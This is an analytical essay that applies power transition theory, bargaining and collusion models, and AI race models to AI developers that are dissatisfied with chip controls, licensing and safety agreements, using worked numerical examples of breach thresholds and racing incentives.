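# What AI developers might do when dissatisfied with the status quo

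## Dissatisfaction and the order AI developers work under

Power transition theory is an international relations theory about when great powers go to war. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They argued that a major war is most likely when a rising state has nearly caught up with the strongest state and is dissatisfied with the international order, meaning the rules and institutions that determine how states divide the benefits of trade, security and influence. A rising state that is satisfied with the order has little reason to fight over it. Much of the current interest in the theory comes from the rise of China.

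Companies that build advanced AI also compete under rules that suit some of them better than others. Governments decide who may buy the best chips and which products need approval. Developers have also made safety agreements, which are voluntary or binding commitments to limit how they build or release AI for safety's sake. If Organski's reasoning carries over, the developer to worry about is one that is close to the leaders and thinks the rules are unfair to it. It is less clear whether such a developer would break its safety agreements, build faster, hire lobbyists or do something else, and these choices have very different consequences for everyone else.

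### Organski's pyramid

Organski saw international order as a pyramid, whereas many theories of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. One dominant state is at the top of the pyramid, the other great powers are just below it, and weaker states are at the lower levels. According to Rauch's *Beyond Peace and War*, the dominant state designs the order to suit its own interests and then defends it, partly by force and partly through international organisations in which it and its allies hold more than their share of the votes. The dominant state and its allies also get most of the benefits. States further down may resent this, but the dominant state can ignore them as long as they stay weak.

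They do not all stay weak, because countries industrialise at different times and grow at different rates. Organski thought the dangerous states were the late growers, those that reached full power "after the existing international order was fully established and the benefits already allocated". Once such a state is strong enough, it has a motive for war, because victory would let it rewrite the rules and bring its benefits into line with its power. Organski held that a clear leader keeps the peace and that equality makes a challenge more likely, contrary to the older balance-of-power view that rough equality between states keeps the peace.

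Greve and Levy (2017) explain in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* that later researchers define "nearly caught up", or parity, as having 80 percent of the dominant state's power. Most of these researchers measure power as economic output multiplied by a state's political capacity. There is no equally accepted number for dissatisfaction. Greve and Levy treat it as the gap between the benefits, including status, that a state receives and those it believes it deserves, together with unhappiness about the rules that produce the gap. Their case is Japan before its war with China in 1894–95. Japanese leaders resented the unequal treaties that Western powers had imposed on them, and as early as 1873 a government minister was speaking of Japan's rightful place among "civilized" states. Japan and China went through several crises over Korea in the following two decades, but Japan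 chose war only after it had reached parity.

The United States is an awkward case for the theory because it passed Britain in economic output between 1875 and 1880 without the two fighting. Supporters of the theory reply that the Americans were satisfied. Jack Levy finds this plausible in *Roundtable XII-2*, by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan. He argues that the United States accepted the liberal order that Britain led and wanted only a larger share of its benefits. Rauch argues instead that the United States kept its distance from European politics and did not try to lead, so the real transition had yet to happen. Both explanations fit the peace equally well, and choosing between them requires evidence of what American leaders wanted at the time, which measures of economic output don't provide.

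The theory also faces deeper objections. Chan lists great-power wars that broke out with no power transition under way, and Levy agrees with Chan that Germany's main aim in the two world wars was to dominate Europe, which makes them poor examples of a fight with Britain for first place in the world. Researchers also disagree about timing. A challenger that attacks before it has caught up will probably lose, so it has reason to wait, which gives the leader a reason to strike first. Statistical tests of the theory have mostly measured power and left out dissatisfaction. The theory is therefore a source of hypotheses about AI developers but a weak basis for forecasts.

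### From grievance to revisionism

A state can be dissatisfied and do nothing. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Levy argues against Chan that small states lack the means to change the order, and that a great power with the means may prefer a course with less risk of war. To account for such differences, Rauch adds a variable called "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has an order of its own in mind, and what means it will accept to get it. A rising, dissatisfied state that lacks this will does not use its opportunity to change the order, while a state with the will and the resentment but without growing power can offer only "powerless criticism". Zhang quotes Behravesh's definition of revisionism as "dissatisfaction activated towards changing" the existing distribution of resources, in ways that involve conflict or tend to cause it.

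The same steps apply to a company. The status quo is the rules and the division of benefits under which AI developers compete at a given time. A grievance is a specific loss that a developer blames on those rules, such as a lost chip order. A dissatisfied developer expects to do better by changing, avoiding or breaking the rules than by accepting them. Many developers will have grievances without being dissatisfied in this sense, since a company can resent a costly reporting duty and still earn far more under the rules than outside them. A revisionist developer is a dissatisfied one that acts to change or escape the rules, lawfully or not. This definition is broader than Behravesh's because it includes a company that sues its regulator and then obeys the judgment.

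### What the order consists of for an AI developer

AI developers need compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips, and governments restrict where those companies may sell them. Regulation sets what developers must test, report or refrain from building. Some governments require, or have considered requiring, a licence or approval before a developer can release a model or sell a service. Developers also need access to markets, because money from customers pays for the next model. There are also safety agreements, many of which bind only the developers that choose to join.

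Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest available capability, are the counterparts of the great powers. The established ones are incumbents, and newer or smaller companies trying to reach the frontier are entrants. An entrant is the natural candidate for Organski's late grower because it arrives after others have signed the chip contracts, won the large customers and advised on the regulations. Parity here means rough equality of capability between a challenger and the leader. It has no single measure comparable to economic output, since a developer can match the leader on programming tests with a fraction of the leader's compute and revenue.

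Organski's model doesn't fully apply to AI developers because the leading developer doesn't set the rules. In his pyramid, the strongest state does, so a challenger that defeats it can rewrite them. For AI developers, legislatures, regulators and export-control offices write most of the rules, and chip suppliers and cloud companies set many of the remaining terms. Incumbents can lobby for rules that suit them, and an entrant may suspect that they have, but an entrant that overtakes them is still subject to the same laws. A developer in dispute with a government therefore gains less from winning the race than a rising state would gain from winning a war.

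Four kinds of grievance recur in disputes over AI policy.

- Exclusion from compute: a developer cannot buy the chips it wants, or cannot buy enough of them, because a government or a supplier will not sell to it.
- Restrictive regulation: the developer may operate, but testing duties, reporting duties or prohibitions add cost and delay that it thinks excessive.
- Licensing that favours incumbents: the rule is the same for everyone on paper, yet a large company with a legal department and an existing product can meet it far more easily than an entrant can.
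- Lost market access: a government closes a country, a sector or its own purchasing to the developer, which loses the revenue.

Organski's followers assumed that the dominant state is satisfied by definition, since it built the order for itself. Chan, Levy and Rauch all reject this assumption, and Rauch observes that the United States has repeatedly defied the norms of an order it created. The assumption would be even less sound for AI developers, because an incumbent works under rules that others wrote. It also has the most to lose from a delayed release, and may well be the most dissatisfied company in the industry. Greve and Levy note that a state can be content with its regional system and unhappy with the global one. Similarly, a Chinese developer could be content with its treatment at home but unhappy with American export controls.

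Rauch warns that because a rising state may be satisfied, policies meant to oppose it can breed the dissatisfaction that makes it dangerous. This warning also applies to export controls and licensing. A government that cuts a developer off from chips may create dissatisfaction in a company that had been willing to live under the rules. But denying chips also slows the developer down and keeps it further from parity, so the same policy that gives it more reason to challenge the order makes it less able to do so. Organski's theory gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

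### Five responses

A developer with a grievance has roughly five courses open to it, and it can follow several at once.

| Response | What the developer does | Does it break a safety agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Keeps to the rules and absorbs the loss | No |
| Seek to change the rules | Lobbies, sues, or bargains for an exemption | No |
| Stay out | Declines to join a safety agreement | No, because it never joined |
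| Defect | Breaks a safety agreement it has joined, openly or in secret | Yes |
| Race harder | Spends more, moves faster or cuts safety work to gain on rivals | Only if it had agreed to limit these things |

Some cases fall near the boundaries. A developer that leaves an agreement under its withdrawal clause is staying out from that date, whereas one that remains a signatory but ignores the terms is defecting. Smuggling chips past an export control is illegal but breaks no safety agreement, so it counts as racing harder.

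A company may break its safety promises in order to go faster, but defection and racing can also happen separately, which people often overlook. Suppose an entrant that has signed no safety agreement doubles its spending on compute and brings its next release forward by three months. It is racing harder but has no agreement to break. A company can also defect without gaining any speed. Suppose an incumbent has promised to let outside evaluators examine each model before release, but shuts them out of one model because it fears a leak of trade secrets. It has broken its promise, even though its own safety tests, budget and release date stay the same.

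The remedies differ as well. Inspections and penalties might have deterred the incumbent, but they would not have affected the entrant, which broke no promise. Only a rule that covered non-members, or an agreement attractive enough to join, could have slowed it. The difference matters most for pacing, the deliberate slowing of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. A pacing agreement can fail because a member cheats, or because an outside developer races ahead while every member keeps its word.

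### Grievance before behaviour

An observer should attribute a developer's behaviour to dissatisfaction only if an earlier loss or statement shows the grievance. The loss might be a cancelled chip order, a refused licence or a fall in sales after a ban, and the statement might be a complaint in a company filing or an internal message. Without such evidence, an observer can easily infer from a broken agreement that the developer was dissatisfied, then give that dissatisfaction as the reason for the breach. Nothing could count against an explanation of that kind.

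Germany between the world wars shows what can go wrong without this check. Power transition theorists had attributed the peace of the Weimar years to Germany's satisfaction with the international order. *Adjusting Power Transition Theory*, which follows German attitudes through the different periods of the republic, found no clear satisfaction. German discontent rose and fell, and throughout the period Germany was weaker than the defenders of the status quo combined. Its calm behaviour was consistent with satisfaction but didn't establish it. A developer that complies may likewise be content, or it may be too weak to do anything else.

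Greve and Levy ran into the same difficulty with aggressive behaviour, so they gave leaders' perceptions more weight than their actions. The German naval expansion that began in 1897, for example, could have been a bid for status or a plan for strategic and economic gain, and the ships would have looked the same in both cases. They also reject military build-ups as a sign of dissatisfaction, because a satisfied state will often arm when its adversary does. Much the same reasoning applies to AI. A developer that doubles its spending after a rival does may have no complaint about the rules, so racing is poor evidence of dissatisfaction.

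Statements are also imperfect evidence of dissatisfaction. Leaders sometimes use the language of humiliation to win support for a policy they want for other reasons, so Greve and Levy give more weight to private remarks and to complaints that form a pattern over time. An AI executive who tells a legislature that a bill will ruin the company is bargaining, at least in part. Internal messages disclosed in court are better evidence, as are filings to investors, where a false statement can lead to a lawsuit. We can infer little from silence, since people voice dissatisfaction more readily than contentment.

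A grievance must come before a developer's action to explain it, but that order isn't enough to show the grievance was the cause, because nearly every developer can point to some earlier loss. The explanation is much stronger if similar developers without the grievance behaved differently, or if the same developer changed course when the rule changed.

### Where companies differ from states

Companies operate under governments and courts. A developer that dislikes a regulation can sue, and the regulator must obey if it loses, whereas no court can reliably compel a dominant state to change the international order when another state objects to it. Trying to change the rules should therefore be far more common among companies than revisionism is among states. Courts can also penalize companies that break binding rules, but they protect voluntary safety agreements much less, because often nobody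 has a clear right to enforce them.

Companies also don't fight wars, so parity matters less for them. It matters in Organski's theory because a state that starts a war while it is much the weaker side will probably lose, perhaps disastrously. A small developer that quietly drops a safety promise runs no comparable risk, so it doesn't need to wait until it has nearly caught up. A developer could therefore defect earlier in its rise than the theory suggests, and over smaller grievances. However, the amount of harm this does probably depends on how capable the developer's models are.

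A company can also leave the contest in ways that a state cannot. A dissatisfied entrant can sell itself to an incumbent, rent compute from a cloud provider abroad, move its headquarters, or stop developing frontier models and build products on someone else's. Each of these takes the developer out of the contest without any breach or race. These exits also bias the record, because the companies left to study are those that stayed.

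Whether a grievance leads to revisionism may also depend on who controls the developer's board. Greve and Levy describe how a nationalist public can push leaders into a hard line by treating compromise as humiliation. Shareholders might press a developer in a similar way if they invested in a frontier company and see it falling behind. They might also urge restraint, since breaking a commitment can bring lawsuits and scare off large customers.

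The comparison with states is closest when a developer's grievance comes from a rivalry between governments. If a company loses access to chips because two countries distrust each other, Organski's theory applies directly to the contest between those countries. The company's own government may be the dissatisfied party, and may give it money, chips or protection from foreign courts. With that support the company can race harder, and its own grievances will explain only part of what it does.

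## When a grievance makes breaking an agreement pay

Bargaining theory defines dissatisfaction exactly. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, models two states that bargain over a territory, either of which can go to war instead of settling. If a state that holds a share q of the territory fights, it wins everything with probability w and otherwise loses everything, and fighting lowers its utility by c either way. Powell calls the state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to keeping its present share. For a state that is indifferent to risk, this means q is less than w − c.

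Take a state with a share of q = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If its chance of winning is w = 0.35, a fight is worth 0.25 to it, which is less than it already has, so it is satisfied. If its chance rises to 0.5, a fight is worth 0.4 and the state is dissatisfied, although its share hasn't changed. A grievance can also make the state dissatisfied, even if w stays at 0.35. If a change in the rules cuts its share from 0.3 to 0.2, it has less than the 0.25 a fight is worth.

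In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the gap between a state's share of power and its share of benefits. A challenger with half the power and half the benefits is satisfied, while one with 30 percent of the power can be dissatisfied if it gets almost none of the benefits. Parity therefore has no special importance in the model, whereas Organski expected trouble near parity. This result is sensitive to the model's details. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman used a different model and found no relation between dissatisfaction and the likelihood of war.

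Dissatisfaction need not lead to a fight either. If each side knows how much a fight would hurt the other, the satisfied side can offer just enough (a share of 0.4 in the example) that the dissatisfied side would gain nothing by fighting. The political scientists Kim and Morrow use this point to argue against power transition theory, saying that rational states would grant a rising state's demands as its power grew, so its grievances could never build up into a major war. The objection is weaker for AI developers, because governments write most of the rules that apply to them, don't revise those rules whenever a company's prospects improve, and may have security reasons not to.

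For a developer, the contest might be an unrestricted race for customers after a safety agreement collapses. Winning the race wouldn't change the law, so q and w should cover only the benefits that developers can take from one another.

### The condition for keeping a repeated agreement

Powell's condition fits an open break that permanently settles the division. A developer can also breach a safety agreement secretly and gain until the other members find out. Cartels have the same problem, since any member can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out economists' standard way to analyse this problem.

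Suppose a developer earns s in every period in which it keeps the agreement. If it breaches, it earns d for one period and p in every period after that, because the other members retaliate. Normally d is larger than s, and s is larger than p. The developer values a payoff one period ahead at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, so δ is its weight on the future. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth s/(1 − δ), and breaching it is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging, we find that the developer does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

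δ ≥ (d − s)/(d − p).

The threshold is the gain from one period of breach divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later period. A high threshold makes an agreement fragile, because only a very patient developer will keep it.

In the basic case that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, two equal firms share the profit and retaliation reduces profits to zero, so the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 with three firms and 0.8 with five, because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by breaking the agreement. The threat of new competitors also weakens an agreement. The two-firm threshold rises to 0.67 if there is an even chance in each period that a newcomer competes the profit away. Above the threshold, it is rational for a firm to keep the agreement if the others do, but Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory offers little help in predicting whether an industry will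 actually settle on cooperation.

### One developer and several grievances

An imaginary developer with s = 10, d = 16 and p = 4 has a threshold of (16 − 10)/(16 − 4), or 0.5. It has no grievance, but it would breach the agreement if its weight on the future were below 0.5. Every member of an agreement has some temptation to breach it, and a grievance makes that temptation larger or smaller.

| Situation | s | d | p | Threshold |
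|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grievance | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Costly licence, which a breaching developer evades | 7 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |
| The same licence, plus a lack of compute | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Costly licence, which the developer pays for in any case | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Developer already shut out | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.00 |

Suppose the government introduces a licence that costs the developer 3 per period, and a developer that broke the safety agreement would also evade the licence. Then s falls to 7 while d and p stay the same, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Testing and reporting duties work the same way. An incumbent ten times as large, with payoffs of 100, 160 and 40, would see its threshold rise only from 0.5 to 0.525 if it paid the same fee. The same rule can therefore give an entrant a reason to breach while barely changing an incumbent's incentives.

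The threshold depends on whether a breach lets the developer escape the loss. If it has to pay for the licence whether or not it keeps the safety agreement, all three payoffs fall by 3 and the threshold stays at 0.5. The developer may be just as angry, but breaking the agreement wouldn't recover any of the money.

Lost market access can be worse. If governments have closed so many markets to a developer that it earns no more inside the agreement than it would after retaliation, p equals s and the threshold is 1. If a breach gains the developer anything, no weight on the future below 1 is then enough to deter it, because the other members have nothing left to take away. The developer could also withdraw openly without losing anything.

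A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent per period, and one of 0.75 to 33 percent. If a period is a year, most companies would easily meet both. The thresholds become hard to meet when the other members need much longer than a year to notice a breach and respond, or when the developer doubts that it will still be in business.

### Motive and means

The formula lets us compare how much denying a developer chips strengthens its motive to breach with how much it reduces its means, which Organski's theory can't do. The developer earns less inside the agreement, so s falls. But with few chips it can't do much with a secret training run, so d falls too. In the table, lack of compute cuts d from 16 to 10 and brings the licensed developer's threshold back from 0.75 to 0.5. The developer therefore has less reason to breach than it had with the licence alone, even though its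 grievance is stronger.

The net effect depends on how much each payoff changes, and equal changes don't cancel out. Starting from a threshold of 0.5, d has to fall by twice as much as s to leave the threshold where it was. If a chip ban cuts s from 10 to 8 and d from 16 to 10, the threshold drops to 0.33 and the agreement becomes safer. If the ban cuts s to 6 and d only to 14, the threshold rises to 0.8. The second outcome is more likely where the developer can find other chips or manage with fewer, and evidence on whether developers can do so would have to come from actual chip denials.

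*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) analyses the closest parallel in economics, a cartel whose members can each produce only a limited amount. Limited capacity reduces both what a firm gains by undercutting the others and its power to punish them. Suppose customers want 100 units and two firms can make 60 each. In the model, the cartel can hold only if firms value next period's profit at least 0.5 times as much as this period's. If 20 units of capacity move from one firm to the other, that threshold rises to 0.67, because the larger firm now has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from its weakened partner. By the same reasoning, a policy that severely limits an entrant's compute could make the incumbent the member most likely to breach, since the entrant could no longer respond by racing. The parallel is loose, because a developer's capability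 doesn't rise in proportion to its chips the way a factory's output rises with its capacity.

A small market share has the opposite effect from small capacity. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with 30 percent of the market and enough capacity to serve all of it has a threshold of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a firm with half the market. Compte and colleagues find that a cartel is therefore easiest to sustain when its members' market shares are proportional to their capacities. This is close to Powell's result that war is least likely when benefits match power. In both models, the greatest risk comes from a member whose means have outgrown its share. Among AI developers, this could be an entrant with a lot of compute but few customers.

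### Three levers for the designers of an agreement

The designers of an agreement can try to change any of the three payoffs. For the developer with the costly licence, whose threshold is 0.75, they can return the threshold to 0.5 by raising s from 7 to 10, cutting d from 16 to 10, or cutting p from 4 to −2. In this example, raising the members' share, s, by 3 has the same effect as cutting either of the other payoffs by 6.

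A larger share could mean cheaper licences for members, government contracts or access to a closed market. The benefit has to depend on membership, because one that the developer would keep after a breach raises all three payoffs equally and so doesn't change its incentive to break the agreement.

Verification makes a breach less profitable by shortening the time before others respond. If the other members need two periods to discover a breach and react, a threshold of 0.5 rises to 0.71, and with four periods it rises to 0.84. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies similar reasoning to two powers whose AI agreement relies on tamper-resistant devices in AI chips. It assumes that keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing, and that a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.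 Breach is then worthwhile only if the first power to defect has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. The paper argues that with fast detection, the defector's chance would be close to 50 percent.

Under Aarne and Petrie's model, a party with a grievance would need a lower chance of winning to justify breaking the agreement. If unfair terms reduced the value of keeping it from 1 to 0.7, a 52 percent chance would be enough. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to a reluctant leader, which is the first lever again. They also warn that devices that block violations outright could increase the reward for getting round them, because the violator would race ahead while rivals were still bound. Their model is about states, and it treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, which they acknowledge may understate how tempting breach is.

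The threat of a heavier loss deters a breach only if the other members will impose it. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the cheat lose more from retaliation than it gained, and that retaliating be in the other members' own interest. Members of a safety agreement who retaliate by dropping their own safety limits also endanger themselves. Models of races in which developers cut safety examine this danger directly. A fine or a halt to chip deliveries avoids this problem, but only if a government or supplier is willing to act. Neither penalty would have much effect on a developer that has already lost its chips and its markets.

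### Promises from a rising developer

Suppose an entrant promises the leading developer that, if the leader supports its access to chips now, it will keep the safety agreement after overtaking the leader. The entrant may be sincere, but once it is ahead it will be able to demand better terms, and no promise it makes now can prevent that. This is a commitment problem, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that it can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

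Suppose a rising state has a 35 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 60 percent chance from the next period onwards, and that a war destroys 10 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. If the leading state fights now, it can expect 0.585 per period, which is 65 percent of what survives. If it waits, it will have to concede 0.54 per period from the next period onwards to keep the peace, leaving it with 0.46. Even if it keeps everything in the first period, waiting is worse if it values each period at more than about 0.77 times the one before. The rising state would promise to demand less later to avoid a war now, but the leading state has no reason to believe the promise.

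The leading AI developer can't go to war, but it can lobby for a licensing requirement that an entrant will struggle to meet, or persuade a cloud company not to serve the entrant. Acting early against a rival that may later break an agreement could create the grievance the leader was worried about.

Compensation in chips makes the problem worse. Powell treats a dispute as a commitment problem if the thing conceded also adds to the recipient's future power, as with the Golan Heights in 1967. Suppose the designers compensate the licensed developer with chips, which raises s from 7 to 10 but also raises d from 16 to 22. The threshold falls only to 0.67, whereas a payment that raised s by the same amount and left d unchanged would have lowered it to 0.5. Money is safer in this respect, but only if the developer can't spend it on chips.

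Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, explains that the two sides can commit to how they divide today's benefits but not future ones. Foreign aid, access to loans, or anything else that lets one side commit to giving more therefore helps. Powell relates the difficulty to the hold-up problem in economics, in which one firm makes an investment that is useful mainly to a particular partner, and the partner then demands better terms.

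Companies have remedies for this that states don't, because courts enforce contracts. A rising developer could deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the agreement, or give its cloud provider the right to cut it off. The deposit would have to grow with the developer. If better models raise the developer's gain from a period of breaking the agreement from 16 to 30, while s stays at 10 and p at 4, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and a deposit that was large enough at signing may become too small.

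### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows the payoffs. But a developer knows better than its rivals or regulators how much a contest would hurt it, and it can gain by exaggerating its grievance. Suppose a developer has an even chance of winning a contest, and fighting would set it back by either 0.1 or 0.02 of the value at stake, so it would accept a share of 0.4 or 0.48 respectively. The other side, which would be set back by 0.1, can't tell which figure is right for the developer. If it offers 0.48, it avoids a contest and keeps 0.52. If it offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when the developer accepts and expects 0.4 when the developer fights. The lower offer is better whenever the developer is more than 60 percent likely to be willing to accept it, so a rational bargainer may accept a risk of conflict of nearly 40 percent.

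Aims can be as hard to judge as costs. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers a declining state that doesn't know whether its rising rival has limited or unlimited aims, and finds that the declining state will generally make a series of concessions. But more information won't always prevent conflict. In the 2006 article, Powell points out that Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, because it had grown more confident about what he wanted. A regulator that learned more about a developer might likewise conclude that no concession it could accept would satisfy the developer.

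Detection is also less certain than the basic formula assumes. If the other members have only a 50 percent chance of discovering a breach in each period, the threshold for the developer without a grievance rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the chance is 10 percent, it rises to 0.91. Members may also suspect a breach that never happened, because when a rival's model suddenly improves, they may be unable to tell a secret training run from a better algorithm. Ivaldi and colleagues analyse a cartel in which a firm that loses its sales doesn't know whether a partner has cheated or demand has collapsed. The firms must sometimes punish when nobody has cheated, because otherwise any firm could cheat and blame the lost sales on a collapse in demand. If demand collapses in one period out of five, the threshold rises from 0.5 to at least 0.625, and if it collapses more than half the time, no such agreement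 can last.

The weight a firm puts on the future can also change. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the prospect of a breakthrough lowers it, because a firm that may soon dominate the market or be driven from it has less reason to fear a future price war. A 25 percent chance of a breakthrough in each period raises the two-firm threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. This is probably the most serious difficulty for pacing agreements, since developers race largely because they expect breakthroughs. In *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2002) finds that what a cartel can sustain also depends on how much the weight on the future varies. An agreement that suits a developer in ordinary years may fail in a year when the developer is running out of cash.

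The people who run a company can gain from a breach that harms the company. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon gives a similar situation as one possible cause of war, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. An executive whose bonus depends on the next release is in a similar position if the fines will arrive after the executive has left. Suppose the company's weight on the future is 0.9, but the executive has a 20 percent chance of leaving in each period and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The executive's own weight is then 0.72. If keeping the agreement is worthwhile only at a weight of 0.75 or more, the executive would gain by breaking it, although the company as a whole would gain by keeping it. Powell also describes conflicts between states that arise because factions within one state can't make binding promises to each other,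 and that wouldn't occur if each state were a single actor. But divisions inside a company can also protect an agreement, because a breach is harder to hide when the safety staff object to it.

Finally, the formula leaves out resentment except where it affects payoffs. One could include it by reducing s. If the developer dislikes belonging to an agreement it considers unfair as much as it would dislike losing 2 per period, s falls from 10 to 8 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This adjustment is too simple if the developer would accept a loss to hurt a rival, because it might then breach even when it expected to be worse off. A small share also doesn't always cause resentment. Greve and Levy note that many weak states with low status accept the rank others give them, and a small developer may similarly regard its few customers and short supply of chips as normal for its size.

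## What race models predict for a developer that is behind

The threshold for keeping a repeated agreement takes a developer's payoffs as given, but those payoffs depend partly on how far ahead or behind the developer is. Race models include that position by giving competitors different capabilities and letting each decide how much safety to give up for speed.

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins, so a weak team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its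 AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Take two teams with μ = 1, each of which thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, while one with 0.9 chooses 0.45. The weaker team takes more risk but still loses, because its capability minus its safety level is 0.2, compared with 0.45 for the stronger team. The overall risk rises to 67 percent, whether each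 team knows only its own capability or both capabilities. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because capability then matters more to winning than skimping on precautions.

### Enmity and the fear of being shut out

Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity", written e, for how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be. A team gets a payoff of 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

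Enmity, e, measures how much a team expects to lose if a rival succeeds, not how much it hates the rival. A developer that expects to rent the winner's models and keep most of its customers might value a rival's success at 0.6, so its enmity would be 0.4. A developer that expects the winner to refuse it access, buy up chips and lobby for a licensing requirement it can't meet might value a rival's success at only 0.2, so its enmity would be 0.8.

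Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. To win, the second team must set its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of about 0.3, and winning would be worth about 0.3 to it. With an enmity of 0.4, letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the second team gains nothing by undercutting the leader. With an enmity of 0.8, letting the leader win is worth only 0.1, so the second team would rather undercut. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.25 to remove that incentive. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

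In this example, the laggard's fear of being shut out leads the leader to take more risk, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent even though the laggard never wins. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the second team's, so a leader with no hostility would cut its safety just as far. Under the same formula, a chip ban can have offsetting effects. If a ban doubled the laggard's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 but also doubled the leader's lead to 0.4, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

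### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about rival states, drops this assumption. In its model, two players learn about a technology over many rounds, and in each round a player can deploy what it has or wait to understand the technology better. Deployment can win the contest, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both players. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e.

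A simplified one-round version shows how the laggard chooses. Suppose the leader will win unless the laggard deploys now. Deploying has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly, after which the leader wins. If the laggard counts disaster as a loss of 1 and the leader winning as a loss of e, its enmity, then it loses e by waiting and an average of 0.2 + 0.5e by deploying, so it deploys if its enmity is above 0.4. If the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5 percent, with the same risk of disaster, it deploys only if its enmity is above 0.8.

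In the full model, Stafford and colleagues similarly find that "capable but frustrated laggards" cut corners when enmity is high and may push the leader into taking more risk too, whereas laggards that are far behind tend to give up. When a capable laggard with high enmity catches up, the danger falls, because the laggard no longer has to gamble to have a chance. Organski, by contrast, expected danger to grow as the challenger approached parity.

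Making the technology safer can also lead a laggard to join the race. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can stay out of the race when its most powerful version carries a disaster risk of between 17 and 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both players always deploy the most powerful version they have. An improvement that cut this risk from 18 to 16 percent could therefore make the race more dangerous overall.

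### A pause between unequal rivals

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that could each develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, they assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe. It can still develop superintelligence first, but this is less likely if its rival races.

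Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. It plays the same part as enmity, since the loser gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race.
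- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead is worth. When σ is small, even a modest lead makes victory very likely.

Each state pauses if C is above a threshold. For the laggard, when the frontrunner pauses, the threshold is

W × P × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1,

where P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The thresholds below are for Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, which give the frontrunner an 88 percent chance.

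| The state pauses if C is at least | W = 0.7 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 2.19 | 3.56 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 11.2 | 16.4 |

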